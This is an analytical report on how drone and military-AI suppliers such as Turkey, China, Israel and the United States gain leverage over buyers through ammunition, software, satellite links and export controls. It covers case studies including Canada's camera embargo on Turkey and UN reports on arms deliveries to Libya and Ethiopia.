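Ukraine is an extreme case. The conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group found in *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (December 2023) that African governments often buy Turkish drones to fight jihadists and other insurgents. Such groups rarely have jammers as strong as Russia's. The TB2's crew, not its software, also picks the targets. For these buyers, last year's software may be good enough, and they depend on the seller for other things.

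### Rockets, cameras, crews and satellites

Ammunition is the clearest case of lock-in, meaning that a customer cannot easily change supplier. Crisis Group found that only Turkish companies make the guided micro-rockets that fit some Turkish drones. Without them, these drones can scout but not strike. How long a buyer can manage without new supplies depends on how many rockets it has and how fast it fires them. An army with 400 rockets has almost four years to find a replacement if it fires two a week, but only 50 days if it fires eight a day.

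Customers also need Turkey to maintain the drones' optics and to frequently upgrade the AI-supported software that makes the weapons more precise. A camera fault can ground an otherwise working drone, because the crew cannot search for a target without a picture.

Training also ties buyers to a seller, but more loosely. Crews take time to learn to operate a large drone, so their army finds it easier to buy the next model from the same maker, with similar controls. People in the industry told Crisis Group that Turkish firms station staff in customer countries for a year or more. By contrast, Bondar found that soldiers can learn to operate a small attack drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. More autonomy therefore makes it easier to retrain a buyer's crews on a rival's product, but it also increases the need for someone to maintain the software.

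Satellite service is the easiest form of support to withdraw, because the provider can change it for every user at once. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine's daily operations run on tens of thousands of commercial satellite terminals, and they call reliance on a single provider a critical vulnerability. In September 2026 the Ukrainian drone commander Yurii Fedorenko warned that many strike crews could lose their effectiveness if the army did not work on replacing the American Starlink network.

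Ukrainian forces reported that terminals on Starshield, Starlink's military version, had been restricted to speeds of about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. The commentator James Marinero recounts the episode in *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any speed limits. Reports disagreed about whether the White House, the Pentagon or Musk had ordered the restriction. Turkey could do the same to customers that control their drones through its Türksat satellites.

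### What follow-on sales reveal about sellers

If this kind of dependence gives sellers power, we would expect them to try to deepen it after the first sale. In *Diplomatic Drones?*, a 2026 article in the European Journal of International Security, Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe looked for signs of this. They used SIPRI's database of arms transfers, which records 294 transfers of military drones between 2001 and 2023. Israel, the United States, Turkey, China and Iran made 275 of them. For each transfer, Boyle and Wolfe checked whether the same seller also supplied the buyer with radars, crewed aircraft, electronic-warfare equipment or counter-drone systems, at the same time or within three years. They did the same for agreements on training, joint operation of the drones and joint investment.

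Sellers can be sorted into three types, following an older SIPRI study. Hegemonic sellers want political influence. They offer related equipment at a discount, sign long contracts for training and maintenance, and may undercut rivals to drive them out of the market. They also try to restrain customers whose wars could embarrass the seller or draw it in. Industrial sellers make some of the same offers for profit and care little about how the customer behaves. Restrictive sellers supply a small circle of allies and have little need to tempt or restrain them.

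| Seller | Drone transfers | Followed by electronic-warfare equipment | Followed by counter-drone systems | Followed by joint investment | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 42 | 83% | 100% | 38% | Hegemonic |
| China | 39 | 51% | 85% | 15% | Hegemonic |
| Iran | 11 | 36% | Half or less | 36% | Hegemonic, to a lesser extent |
| Israel | 101 | 30% | Half or less | 36% | Industrial |
| United States | 82 | 43% | Half or less | 2% | Restrictive |

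"Followed by" includes sales made at the same time as the drones. Turkey stands out for selling counter-drone systems to all its drone customers. It also reached training agreements after 24% of its sales, compared with about 2% for Israel and the United States. Israel made 36 of the 64 joint investment agreements, but it also sold by far the most drones, and Turkey's rate is slightly higher. Boyle and Wolfe classify Israel as industrial partly because it offers little training or joint operation. Its firms often work with local companies that sell the drones under their own names.

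These patterns have only modest statistical support. Boyle and Wolfe set up 35 regression models, covering five sellers and seven kinds of follow-up, and controlled for the buyer's military spending and whether it was a democracy. Eight gave significant results. Chance alone would produce about two at the 5% threshold, or three or four at the 10% threshold that the article also reports, so some of the eight probably reflect real patterns. They include Turkey's tendency to offer training, Israel's to invest jointly and China's to sell counter-drone systems. The method could not test Turkey's counter-drone sales, because all of Turkey's customers bought these systems and the method needs some who did not.

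For military AI, the main weakness of Boyle and Wolfe's data is incomplete coverage. For lack of reliable sales figures, they exclude loitering munitions and the smallest drones, the weapons in which AI guidance has spread fastest. They also do not count software updates. Their figures for electronic-warfare and counter-drone equipment come from automated searches of trade journals and industry websites, which miss confidential deals.

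The study also cannot show that drone sales cause the later sales. As Boyle and Wolfe acknowledge, two governments that already trust each other may trade drones, radars and training without any of these leading to the others. Their results held when they accounted for earlier defence agreements, but their data on those agreements ended in 2010. They treat follow-on sales as attempts to gain leverage and do not measure whether any buyer changed its behaviour. On Turkish lock-in, they quote Crisis Group's findings about rockets, optics and software, so the two sources are not independent on that point. They also repeat the overstated claim that a Turkish official revealed a kill switch.

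Their case study of Pakistan is more informative about how long lock-in lasts, because Pakistan eventually found another supplier. China sold Pakistan 53 Wing Loong drones, 50 CH-3s and 10 CH-4As between 2011 and 2019, with deep price cuts on one large order. Pakistan then had to keep buying Chinese AR-1 missiles for its CH-4s, despite the missiles' high failure rate. Unhappy with this, it bought TB2s from Turkey in 2021 and the larger Akinci in 2022. Turkey then provided electronic-warfare equipment, counter-drone systems and training.

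### The F-35: old software and missing parts

Critics of the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many US allies fly, have also increasingly focused on the support it needs every week rather than on a possible kill switch. In March 2025, when European governments were worried about Washington's reliability, the Pentagon office in charge of the programme denied that the aircraft had such a switch, and nobody has since shown otherwise. Business AM's *F-35* (2026) describes a strategic dependence through software and logistics run by the United States, and Marinero similarly argues that Washington has operational control without a literal switch.

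The F-35's closest equivalent to a recognition model is its mission data, a library of the radars and other threats its sensors may detect. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, some with allied staff, prepare this data. An F-35 with an old library still flies, but it may fail to recognise a new air-defence radar.

Spare parts have caused problems even though nobody in Washington decided to withhold them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the Pentagon's official records omit more than 17,000 F-35 parts worth at least $1.3 billion (D'Urso 2026, *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*). The parts belong to a global inventory, and the auditors are concerned about the programme's record-keeping (Peck 2026, *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds*). Only a quarter of the fleet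 could perform all its missions in fiscal 2025 (Scanlon 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*). A foreign air force waiting for a part cannot easily tell whether politics or poor bookkeeping is causing the delay.

Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, used Defense Department documents to report that two partners had threatened to leave in a dispute over ALIS, the aircraft's logistics software at the time, which sent data about foreign operators' aircraft to the United States. Buyers that had spent billions and helped to build the aircraft had some influence over its maker. But building parts does not give a country control over the whole aircraft. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) says that European firms make components and do maintenance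 while the source code, mission systems and engines stay under American control. A Chinese military outlet has an interest in discouraging these purchases, but its description of who does what is broadly right.

A middle power that sells drones has less leverage over its buyers than the United States has over F-35 users. Few other countries make stealth fighters, and a buyer keeps them for decades. Crisis Group put the price of a TB2 drone at about $5 million, a quarter of the price of the leading American armed drone, and several countries make alternatives. The seller's leverage comes closest to that of the United States when the buyer is already at war and has built its whole drone force around one foreign supplier.

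### How buyers reduce their dependence, and what sellers concede

Local production solves the problem of repairs first. Quantum Systems opened a factory in Ukraine in April 2024 and now makes 40 to 80 Vector drones there a month. Its Ukrainian branch used to forward damage reports to engineers in Germany but now handles most cases itself. Its vehicles can collect a damaged drone from an agreed place near the front as early as the next day. By 2024 it had repaired about 200 of the more than 700 Vectors supplied to the army. Ukraine still relies on the German company for the drone's design and on the German government, whose aid programme pays for service, training and research.

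Turkish exporters have offered local production too. Crisis Group lists a co-production arrangement with Saudi Arabia, an agreement to build TB2s in Ukraine that was still in the works at the end of 2023, and talks about making another drone, the Anka-S, in Nigeria. Boyle and Wolfe report that Turkey is helping Pakistan build warheads for its Turkish drones near Rawalpindi. A warhead factory is more useful than an airframe assembly line to a buyer worried about running out of ammunition, because a country at war uses up warheads faster than airframes.

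Bargil, who heads an Israeli security company, argues in the opinion article *Chinese drones solved an immediate need* that a state should control a system's overall design, software, communications and encryption, but need not make every motor, chip and camera itself as long as it can replace them. Bargil's company may gain from such a policy. The distinction is still useful, because an army can stockpile motors before a crisis but not the updates it will need if the enemy invents new camouflage.

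Sellers concede least on software. Turkish industry representatives and analysts told Crisis Group that Turkish exporters share more know-how than their competitors, including about the drones' operating systems, so that trained buyers can fly the drones without help. But rewriting the software or retraining its models would take source code and training data, which Turkey does not want to be obliged to share.

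Ukraine offers foreign companies a little more, at least for state-owned designs. Under a procedure that came into force on 2 July 2026, they can apply for licences to use these designs, but not those of private firms, according to Baker McKenzie. Before committing, they may be able to study technical documents under a confidentiality agreement and build prototypes at their own expense. A licence can allow sublicensing, but the state can cancel the licence if the holder does not use the design in time. Baker McKenzie does not mention any right to the data used to train a model.

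Buyers can also insist on open interfaces, which are published technical standards that let parts from different makers work together. Ukraine's drone industry has made much progress toward this. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs about $50 to $100 and fits the most common FPV drones, and dozens of manufacturers use it. ZIR's similar kit fits almost any strike drone, although adapting it to a new model takes several weeks to a month. Ukrainian drones can also take foreign software in this way. Janes reports that the US-German company Auterion fits its Skynode S guidance computer to Ukrainian Shrike drones.

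Open interfaces can shift the buyer's dependence to another company. Auterion's operating system can coordinate drones from different makers, and a joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix plans to supply thousands of drones that run on it, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*. An army could then replace any of the airframes, but replacing the software they all share would be much harder. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend systems that keep working when one part fails and a mix of satellite and ground-based links. An army could likewise keep a second guidance program that it has already tested on its own drones.

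Like Pakistan, buyers commonly turn to a second supplier. Crisis Group notes that Morocco flies Turkish, Chinese and Israeli drones, and that Algeria has ordered from both Turkey and China. No single government can disarm either country. The drawback is duplication, because each type of drone needs its own rockets, spare parts and trained crews. Decentralised buying helped Ukraine move quickly early in the war, but The Strategist reports that by 2025 it had produced a "zoo" of incompatible systems.

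Buyers can bargain for better terms because sellers also need something from them. An industry representative told Crisis Group that new customers' experience of heat, humidity and terrain helps Turkish firms improve their drones. A buyer at war, such as Ukraine, depends most on support but also has the most valuable data to trade. According to an analysis from RUSI, a London defence institute, buyers need regular improvements without feeling exposed to the supplier, which "will at least complicate contracting terms".

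Russia went furthest in reducing its dependence on its supplier, by building its own version of Iran's Shahed, the Geran. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian engineers have since changed its navigation, communications, payload and engine, testing improvised modifications in combat and, within weeks, standardising those that work. Few of Iran's other customers could do this. It took a large arms industry, a long war that supplied constant test results, and a design simple enough for the buyer to build and modify itself.

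## Do these exporters answer to suppliers of their own?

Most of them do. Baykar makes the TB2 drone in Turkey, but ProPublica reported in 2022 that TB2 wreckage from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh contained an Austrian engine, a Californian satellite-navigation receiver and a Canadian camera. The foreign maker of such a part, or the maker's government, can impose an upstream limit by refusing to deliver, or by delivering only if the finished weapon stays out of certain countries. Providers of satellite services and AI models can do the same, and can also cut off a service they already provide.

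A supplier's limit matters little if the exporter can easily buy or make a substitute, or if the supplier never learns where the weapon went. Canada's attempt to control its cameras is unusually well documented because members of parliament obtained the government's files.

### Canadian cameras on Turkish drones

The TB2 drone's camera came from L3Harris Wescam, an Ontario company with an American parent. It hangs in a turret under the drone and has a laser that marks targets for guided munitions. Every TB2 carried one in the drone's early years, according to *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye*, published by the Canadian disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares. Ploughshares estimates that Canada exported up to C$301 million of these sensors to Turkey between 2017 and early 2020. A witness told Canadian MPs that the drones could not launch modern air strikes without the sensors,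 according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

In October 2019, after Turkey sent troops into north-eastern Syria, Canada stopped issuing new permits for exports to Turkey, though companies with valid permits could keep shipping. Turkey then offered assurances, which Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, later set out in its *Final report*. In March 2020 a senior official of Turkey's defence industry agency wrote that Turkey would not pass Canadian cameras to any third party. In April the Turkish foreign minister told his Canadian counterpart that Turkey needed the cameras for drones in Idlib, in north-western Syria. Canada began to allow exceptions that month, and its foreign minister approved new camera permits in May.

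War broke out in Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September. Ploughshares identified the Canadian cameras in strike videos that Azerbaijan published, and Armenian officials posted a photograph of wreckage with a tag showing a serial number. Wescam would not vouch for the photograph, but it told Canadian investigators that it had delivered a camera with that number in September 2020, under a permit that named the Turkish navy as the end user.

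Canada suspended the relevant permits on 5 October 2020 and cancelled them on 12 April 2021, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits* (2021). Turkey had tried to prevent the cancellation. ProPublica reports that less than two weeks after the suspension, President Erdoğan phoned Prime Minister Trudeau and unexpectedly put on President Zelensky, who wanted more TB2s.

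The investigators had trouble deciding whether anyone had broken a promise. Baykar had signed an undertaking not to "divert, re‑export or transfer" the cameras. Officials concluded that it had kept this undertaking, and that selling the drones directly to Azerbaijan would not have broken it. They reasoned that a camera is re-exported only if it leaves Turkey in the state in which it arrived, and Baykar had built the cameras into a new product. The Turkish government's letters were more ambiguous, and officials said only that the government's conduct "could be interpreted as being inconsistent" with them.

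One witness at a parliamentary inquiry called this reasoning a loophole, and another said officials should not treat the targeting system as a minor component because it is the eyes of the machine. Global Affairs Canada told the inquiry that it has no legal authority over the re-export of Canadian goods from one foreign country to another, according to *Assessing Risk, Preventing Diversion and Increasing Transparency*, by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Development. Canada could ask for promises and stop later shipments, but it could not control cameras already in Turkey. By the reasoning the witnesses criticized, a foreign recognition model installed in a Turkish drone could leave Turkey without counting as a re-export.

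### What the ban achieved

Turkey already had a substitute in the CATS targeting camera, made by the Turkish company Aselsan. The air force took it into service on another drone in September 2018, according to C4 Defence's *ASELSAN’s CATS System Enters Turkish İnventory On Anka-S UAV* (2018). In November 2020, a month after Canada's suspension, a TB2 used CATS to guide a munition to a test target. Baykar later ordered $17.6 million of CATS equipment for delivery in 2023 and 2024, and its general manager said that CATS had gone to 12 countries. Baykar also had a foreign alternative, a camera that the German company Hensoldt supplied and its South African subsidiary developed. Hensoldt told ProPublica that the camera had no parts covered by German export controls.

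In May 2026 Selçuk Bayraktar said that informal sanctions against Baykar after the Karabakh war had accelerated local production (*Bayraktar*, 2026, from the Azerbaijani news agency Report). This is plausible for the TB2's camera, CATS. İsmail Demir, then head of the defence industry agency, said that Turkey had sped up its work on CATS once Canada imposed its embargo (TurDef's *Turkey’s E/O Response to Canada*). But CATS had already been in service for two years by then, so the embargo only hastened its use on the TB2. Bastian's *Turkey* (2024) traces the country's wider effort to make its own weapons to the American embargo of 1975–1978, which followed Turkey's intervention in Cyprus.

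Trade figures also suggest that Turkish manufacturers still wanted the Canadian camera. Canada lifted its restrictions in January 2024, and Ploughshares estimates that Canada exported up to C$123 million of sensors to Turkey between June 2024 and March 2025. That is about C$12 million a month, compared with roughly C$8 million before the ban. Both figures are upper estimates, and some of the new orders may have made up for orders missed during the ban. Even so, Turkey would have had little reason to buy so many sensors if it had a fully satisfactory camera of its own.

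The ban therefore hurt Turkey more than its officials admitted, but it did not change where Turkish drones went. Azerbaijan's drones already had their cameras when Ottawa acted on the ninth day of the war. Baykar kept growing, with exports of $1.76 billion in 2023, according to Bastian. Ploughshares argues that the diversion to Azerbaijan would almost certainly have been impossible if Canada had kept its 2019 suspension. That is doubtful for the one camera investigators traced, because Wescam shipped it under a permit approved in September 2019, which the suspension left valid.

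Canada lifted the ban over Sweden's entry into NATO, not because Turkey had changed its conduct. Ottawa had tied the issue to Turkey's acceptance of Sweden and dropped the restrictions days after Turkey agreed, according to Reuters' *Canada drops weapons export controls to Turkey, including drone technology* (2024). Under a new condition in Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1108* (2024), Turkey must state whether it will transfer an item to a country outside NATO other than Ukraine, including when the item is "incorporated into a weapons system". This addresses the gap that the investigators had found. But the condition applies only when a Turkish state body is the final user, and Turkey has to declare a transfer, not obtain Canada's consent.

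*Canada eyes Turkey as a fellow mid-power ally in weapons development* (Yaylali, 2026) reports that Canada's procurement minister, Stephen Fuhr, sought cooperation with Turkey on drones in May 2026 and avoided a question about whether the embargo had been worth it. In October Ottawa began early talks on buying Turkish surveillance drones, according to *Devran döndü! Türkiye'ye yaptırım uygulayan Kanada İHA'lara talip* (Haberler, 2026). Later that month Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was "more in need of Turkish expertise", though it would keep its export controls, according to *Canada ‘in need of Turkish expertise’ to strengthen its defenses* (Hürriyet Daily News). Canada would find it harder to impose another ban on Turkey if Turkey supplied Canada's drones.

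### Washington's say over other countries' sales

The United States claims the authority over re-exports that Canada lacks. The maker of a foreign weapon generally needs American permission to sell it to another country if it contains a part from the US munitions list, however small. The rules for commercial parts are looser and usually apply to a foreign product only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for sales to a few embargoed countries. A $5 million TB2 could therefore contain up to $1.25 million of such parts without needing a US licence for most sales.

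Turkey lost a large order under the stricter system. In 2018 Pakistan agreed to buy 30 T129 attack helicopters for about $1.5 billion. The T129's two engines are made by a joint venture between the American company Honeywell and Britain's Rolls-Royce, and Washington did not issue the export licence. In March 2021 Erdoğan's spokesman said that the United States had blocked the sale. Pakistan gave up on the deal and later bought Chinese helicopters. Washington let Turkey sell six T129s to the Philippines, so it evidently objected to Pakistan as a customer.

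The T129 is not an AI weapon, but uncrewed aircraft need engines too. Early Kizilelma combat jets flew with Ukrainian engines, which could give Kyiv a say over some of Baykar's sales. Washington has similar leverage over Turkey's crewed KAAN fighter, whose prototypes use American engines. Indonesia signed a contract for 48 KAANs in 2025, but Turkey's foreign minister said that September that Congress was holding up the licences for more engines.

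Washington can also stop a sale without having supplied any parts, as Israel found with the Harpy, its radar-hunting loitering munition. Israel sold Harpys to China in the 1990s. In 2004 China sent some back for work that Israel called routine maintenance and the Pentagon considered an upgrade. American officials feared that China would use them against Taiwan or US forces, and demanded that Israel keep them. Israel replied that the Harpy was its own design and contained no American technology.

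The Pentagon could not rely on a licence in that case, so it suspended cooperation with Israel on several projects, including Israel's part in developing the F-35 fighter. Israel reportedly returned the drones to China without the upgrade. In August 2005 it signed an understanding with Washington about future arms sales, and American cooperation resumed. The dispute also led to Israel's 2007 export-control law.

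The pressure worked on Israel, which has avoided major arms sales to China since then. But China kept the Harpys it already had, and in 2017 it displayed the ASN-301, a munition that closely resembles the Harpy.

Washington could have put similar pressure on Turkey over the TB2, but it did not. Members of Congress asked the Biden administration in 2021 to suspend exports of technology that Baykar could use. A former State Department official told ProPublica that the government could also have put Baykar on a sanctions list, making it illegal for American companies to deal with the firm. The administration only raised its concerns about Ethiopia. Turkey is a NATO ally, and after Russia's 2022 invasion some members of the same Congress were praising the TB2 in Ukrainian hands.

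### Why chips are harder to control than engines

American arms experts told ProPublica that they had found no breach of export rules in the US parts in Baykar's TB2. Many of the parts were commercial products of the kind also used in video cameras and self-driving cars, and Turkey was on a list of countries that could import many of them without individual approval. Six American manufacturers told ProPublica that they had stopped direct sales of parts that Baykar could use, but experts doubted that this would keep the parts from Baykar, because distributors and resellers could still supply them.

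Sanctions have not solved the problem either. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's study for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, examines photographs and reports of captured Lancets, which are Russian loitering munitions. The drones contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition models on board. The satellite-navigation module was Swiss. The motor was a Czech model popular with model-aircraft hobbyists, and in some images tape covered the manufacturer's logo. The manufacturer said that it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that this motor had probably come through a third party.

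An engine maker has far fewer customers to watch than Nvidia does. Pakistan's 30 helicopters needed 60 engines plus spares, all from one manufacturer, and each engine had a serial number and needed trained mechanics and a steady supply of parts. An exporter that loses access to its engine must redesign and retest the aircraft around another one. Nvidia's Jetson TX2 module is about the size of a credit card, and a thousand would fit in a car. Nvidia sells such modules for robots, cameras and factory machines, and cannot switch them off after a sale because they run without contacting the company. Resellers can pass a module through several countries before it reaches a weapons factory, and Faragasso found several of the Lancet's parts on sale on the Chinese website Alibaba.

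The buyer of a chip can also change suppliers more easily. Engineers have to adapt and test their software for the new chip, but they do not have to redesign the airframe. A manufacturer that cannot get Nvidia's hardware can settle for a cheaper chip and a smaller recognition model, as Ukrainian firms do.

Faragasso recommends that manufacturers sell critical parts directly instead of through distributors, check end users more strictly and stop sending some parts to China. Such measures would probably raise prices and cause delays, which matters more to a factory building thousands of drones a month than to a workshop building dozens. They would also work better against Turkey, which buys openly and could lose legal access, than against Russia, which already pays smugglers.

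### Satellite links and rented AI models

Suppliers have more control over a service than over a chip. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article, attributes this to Elon Musk's decision not to activate Starlink in the area. Musk has said that the service was not active near Crimea and that he refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. In both accounts, an American businessman's decision limited how far a Ukrainian weapon could go. If Ukraine exported a sea drone that relied on Starlink, the buyer would depend on SpaceX as well as Ukraine.

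Satellite images raise the same problem for targeting software. Gupta reports that the American company Planet Labs announced it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, with case-by-case exceptions. An army whose software finds targets in commercial images could lose access to those images even if it had no part in the war.

Armed forces outside the United States also use American commercial AI. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven targeting and planning software in 2025. The Associated Press reported that year that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI products after October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls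 collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft acted openly and under its own terms of service. The unit lost these services even though Israel is a major arms exporter and a close US ally.

Governments can put pressure on the providers too. Gupta writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company tried to restrict the use of its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could challenge the decision in American courts, but Gupta argues that a foreign army has no comparable way to contest a cut-off. The directive that made Anthropic suspend two models came after Gupta's article and supports its main point.

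Gupta also gives a more unusual warning, about a "soft kill switch". A provider could slow its responses, make the model less accurate or replace it with an older version, perhaps at its government's request, and the customer might never be sure it had happened. The article cites no case in which a provider has done this to a foreign army. Its example, a 200-millisecond delay in a targeting system, is less worrying than it sounds, because a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h moves only about three metres in that time and munitions with terminal guidance steer using onboard systems. Planning software can usually tolerate such a delay too.

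A loss of accuracy would matter more, and an army could miss it. Suppose an army rents a model that labels 90% of surveillance pictures correctly, and checks it each week on 400 new pictures. A fall to 80% would stand out, but a fall to 88% would look like chance, and the army would need about 8,000 pictures to detect it as reliably as the fall to 80%. Even then, it could not tell sabotage from a badly tested update. Gupta proposes contracts that require providers to disclose material changes to a model and forbid them to withdraw service unilaterally during a conflict. Such a contract would help against a provider acting on its own, but probably not against an order from the provider's government.

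An army can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the model on its own servers, where nobody can change it remotely. It would then have to update the model itself, and it would still need foreign hardware. Gupta notes that India's national AI programme has deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors, all foreign, and that South Korea's project to build its own models runs on Nvidia chips rented from Korean cloud companies. If Washington cut off new chips, Seoul could keep using the models it had already trained but would struggle to train larger ones.

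## Have the limits held once the weapons were in use?

The limits have usually not held, although several of these sellers had set few that a buyer could break. The table compares five wars using the same questions.

| War | Limit on the weapons | What happened | Known response of the seller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, from 2019 | UN arms embargo | Turkey and the Emirates armed opposite sides | They broke the embargo themselves | Strong on deliveries, weak on autonomous attacks |
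| Ethiopia, from 2021 | Turkish terms said to forbid targeting civilians | A TB2 struck a camp for displaced people | A brief halt to exports, by one official's account | Strong on the strike, weak on the halt |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | UN restrictions on Iranian transfers, until October 2023 | Russia began building Shaheds itself | Iran helped | Strong |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | None known | Each side used foreign-designed drones | Turkey and Israel backed their customers | Mostly claims by the two armies |
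| Sudan, from 2023 | UN embargo on Darfur only | Both sides obtained imported drones | None known | Mixed |

### Libya: the sellers broke the embargo

The UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to Libya in 2011. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, who commands forces in the east of the country, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey armed that government, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia armed Haftar. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the UN investigators who monitor compliance, called the embargo "totally ineffective" and described the violations by the two sides' direct backers as "extensive, blatant and with complete disregard for the sanctions measures".

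The investigators reconstructed some deliveries in detail. In January 2020 the cargo ship Bana left the Turkish port of Mersin, declaring Tunisia as its destination. Three of its crew later testified to Italian authorities that it was carrying tanks, trucks with rocket launchers and ten Turkish soldiers. The crew repeatedly switched off the ship's tracking signal, and two Turkish frigates escorted it to Tripoli. Italy seized the ship when it reached Genoa. That June, EU naval vessels tried three times in one day to inspect another freighter, the Cirkin. Three Turkish frigates kept them away, and the ship unloaded in Misrata the next day.

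The Emirates, which denies arming Haftar, relied on cargo aircraft. Kazakhstan's aviation authority suspended or revoked the operating certificates of three airlines on the route, and the UN panel found that this forced the Emirates to use its own military transports. This was one of the few measures that made the supply line harder to run, and Kazakhstan had not sold the drones to either side.

The panel also listed an Israeli-made Harpy and a Polish-made Warmate, both loitering munitions, without saying which state supplied them. Turkey has bought Harpys, so this one may have come from Turkish stocks, in which case Israel's control over re-export failed too.

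### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The 2021 report became famous for two sentences about STM's Kargu-2 munition, in a paragraph on the Tripoli government's counter-offensive, which began in late March 2020. In the first, the panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces. In the second, it wrote that the systems' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

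The "or" in the first sentence leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone hit any particular convoy. The second sentence describes programming, not an attack. The panel did not write that an autonomous attack killed or wounded anyone. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph were Pantsir air-defence systems that the Emirates had supplied, not people.

The panel offered little support for either sentence. It cited a confidential source for a claim about Turkish jamming in the same paragraph, but only a one-page infographic for the Kargu-2. It said it had identified the weapon in Libya on 27 May 2020 but gave no date for any attack. News reports nevertheless dated the attack to March, among them the NPR story republished as Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021). The same story quotes two sceptical European defence scholars. Jack McDonald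 of King's College London noted that the panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously or manually, and Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether it had caused any casualties.

Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who did most to draw attention to the passage, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". He added that it was capable of attacking people autonomously and that verification would be difficult.

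STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Özgür Güleryüz, then its chief executive, said the company used autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, according to The EurAsian Times. He added that a human should stay in the loop. But software that can tell a person from a vehicle can already do much of what an autonomous weapon must do to choose a target. The denial is therefore better evidence of STM's policy than of what the Kargu-2 could do if a customer, or the Turkish troops in Libya, used it differently.

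A flight log or a crew member's testimony could settle the question, but nobody has published either. The evidence that Turkey sent the Kargu-2 into a country under embargo is much stronger. If the panel was right about the programming, no limit in the software prevented crews from using the weapon without a data link.

### Libya since the ceasefire

The two sides agreed a ceasefire in October 2020, but the deliveries did not stop. In its latest report, which covers October 2024 to February 2026, the UN panel found continuous breaches of the embargo and named Turkey, Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan among the states responsible (Lester, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, 2026). The panel also faulted the EU's naval mission, which has a budget of more than €16 million. The mission "failed to implement its mandate" in the case of a ship called the Aya 1 and did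 not identify the military cargo on board, according to Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation Irini on arms trafficking* (2026). The Security Council has unanimously extended the sanctions until August 2027 (UNSMIL, *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027*, 2026).

Turkish drones now appear to be based with both of Libya's rival forces. In April 2026, Dziadosz, McNicholas and K reported for Reuters that satellite images of Al Khadim, one of Haftar's airbases, showed two aircraft resembling TB2s. Three weapons experts said they were probably TB2s, partly because of the distinctive antennas on the ground-control units nearby. The reporters could not establish who had supplied them, and neither Turkey nor Baykar answered their questions. Binnie reported in *Akinci UAVs deployed to eastern Libya* that at least two of the larger Akinci drones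 appeared at the same base in August.

The UN panel also found that "identical" underground drone facilities were under construction at two western airbases and at Al Khadim. It did not name the state building them but said they were designed for Bayraktar drones, according to *Libyan factions building matching UAV bunkers* (Binnie, 2026).

If Turkey is supplying both sides, it may have more influence over Libya than it had in 2019, because each side would need Turkish rockets and repairs to fight the other. It may even control Haftar's drones directly. Anas El Gomati, who heads a Libyan think tank, told Reuters that Haftar's forces were not known to have the expertise to fly such drones, and asked who was operating them. A seller whose own crews fly the aircraft does not need a kill switch, since it can order them not to take off. But a government with that much control also shares responsibility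 for what the aircraft do.

### Ethiopia: a promise about civilians

Ethiopia's government had been fighting rebels from the northern region of Tigray for nine months when Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed signed a military pact in Turkey on 18 August 2021. Flight records show that two days later an Ethiopian Airlines charter left an airfield near Istanbul that is known for testing and exporting drones. ProPublica found at least three such flights in about a month. By the end of the year, Turkey's defence exports to Ethiopia had risen from almost nothing to $60 million, according to a policy brief by the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian research centre. Ethiopia was also buying from other countries, and the brief cites 51 suspicious cargo flights in September and October 2021, 45 from the Emirates and six from Iran.

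Accounts differ on what Ethiopia had promised in return. Turkish officials told Crisis Group that their sales agreements prohibit targeting civilians, among other things, and that Turkey refuses to sell to countries it expects to break humanitarian law. Some Western defence experts told Crisis Group that Turkey had a "no-questions-asked policy", and the Egmont Institute maintains that Turkey imposes no human rights conditions on African buyers. Nobody has published an agreement that would settle this. The difference may matter little in practice, because a buyer can ignore a clause if the seller never checks compliance.

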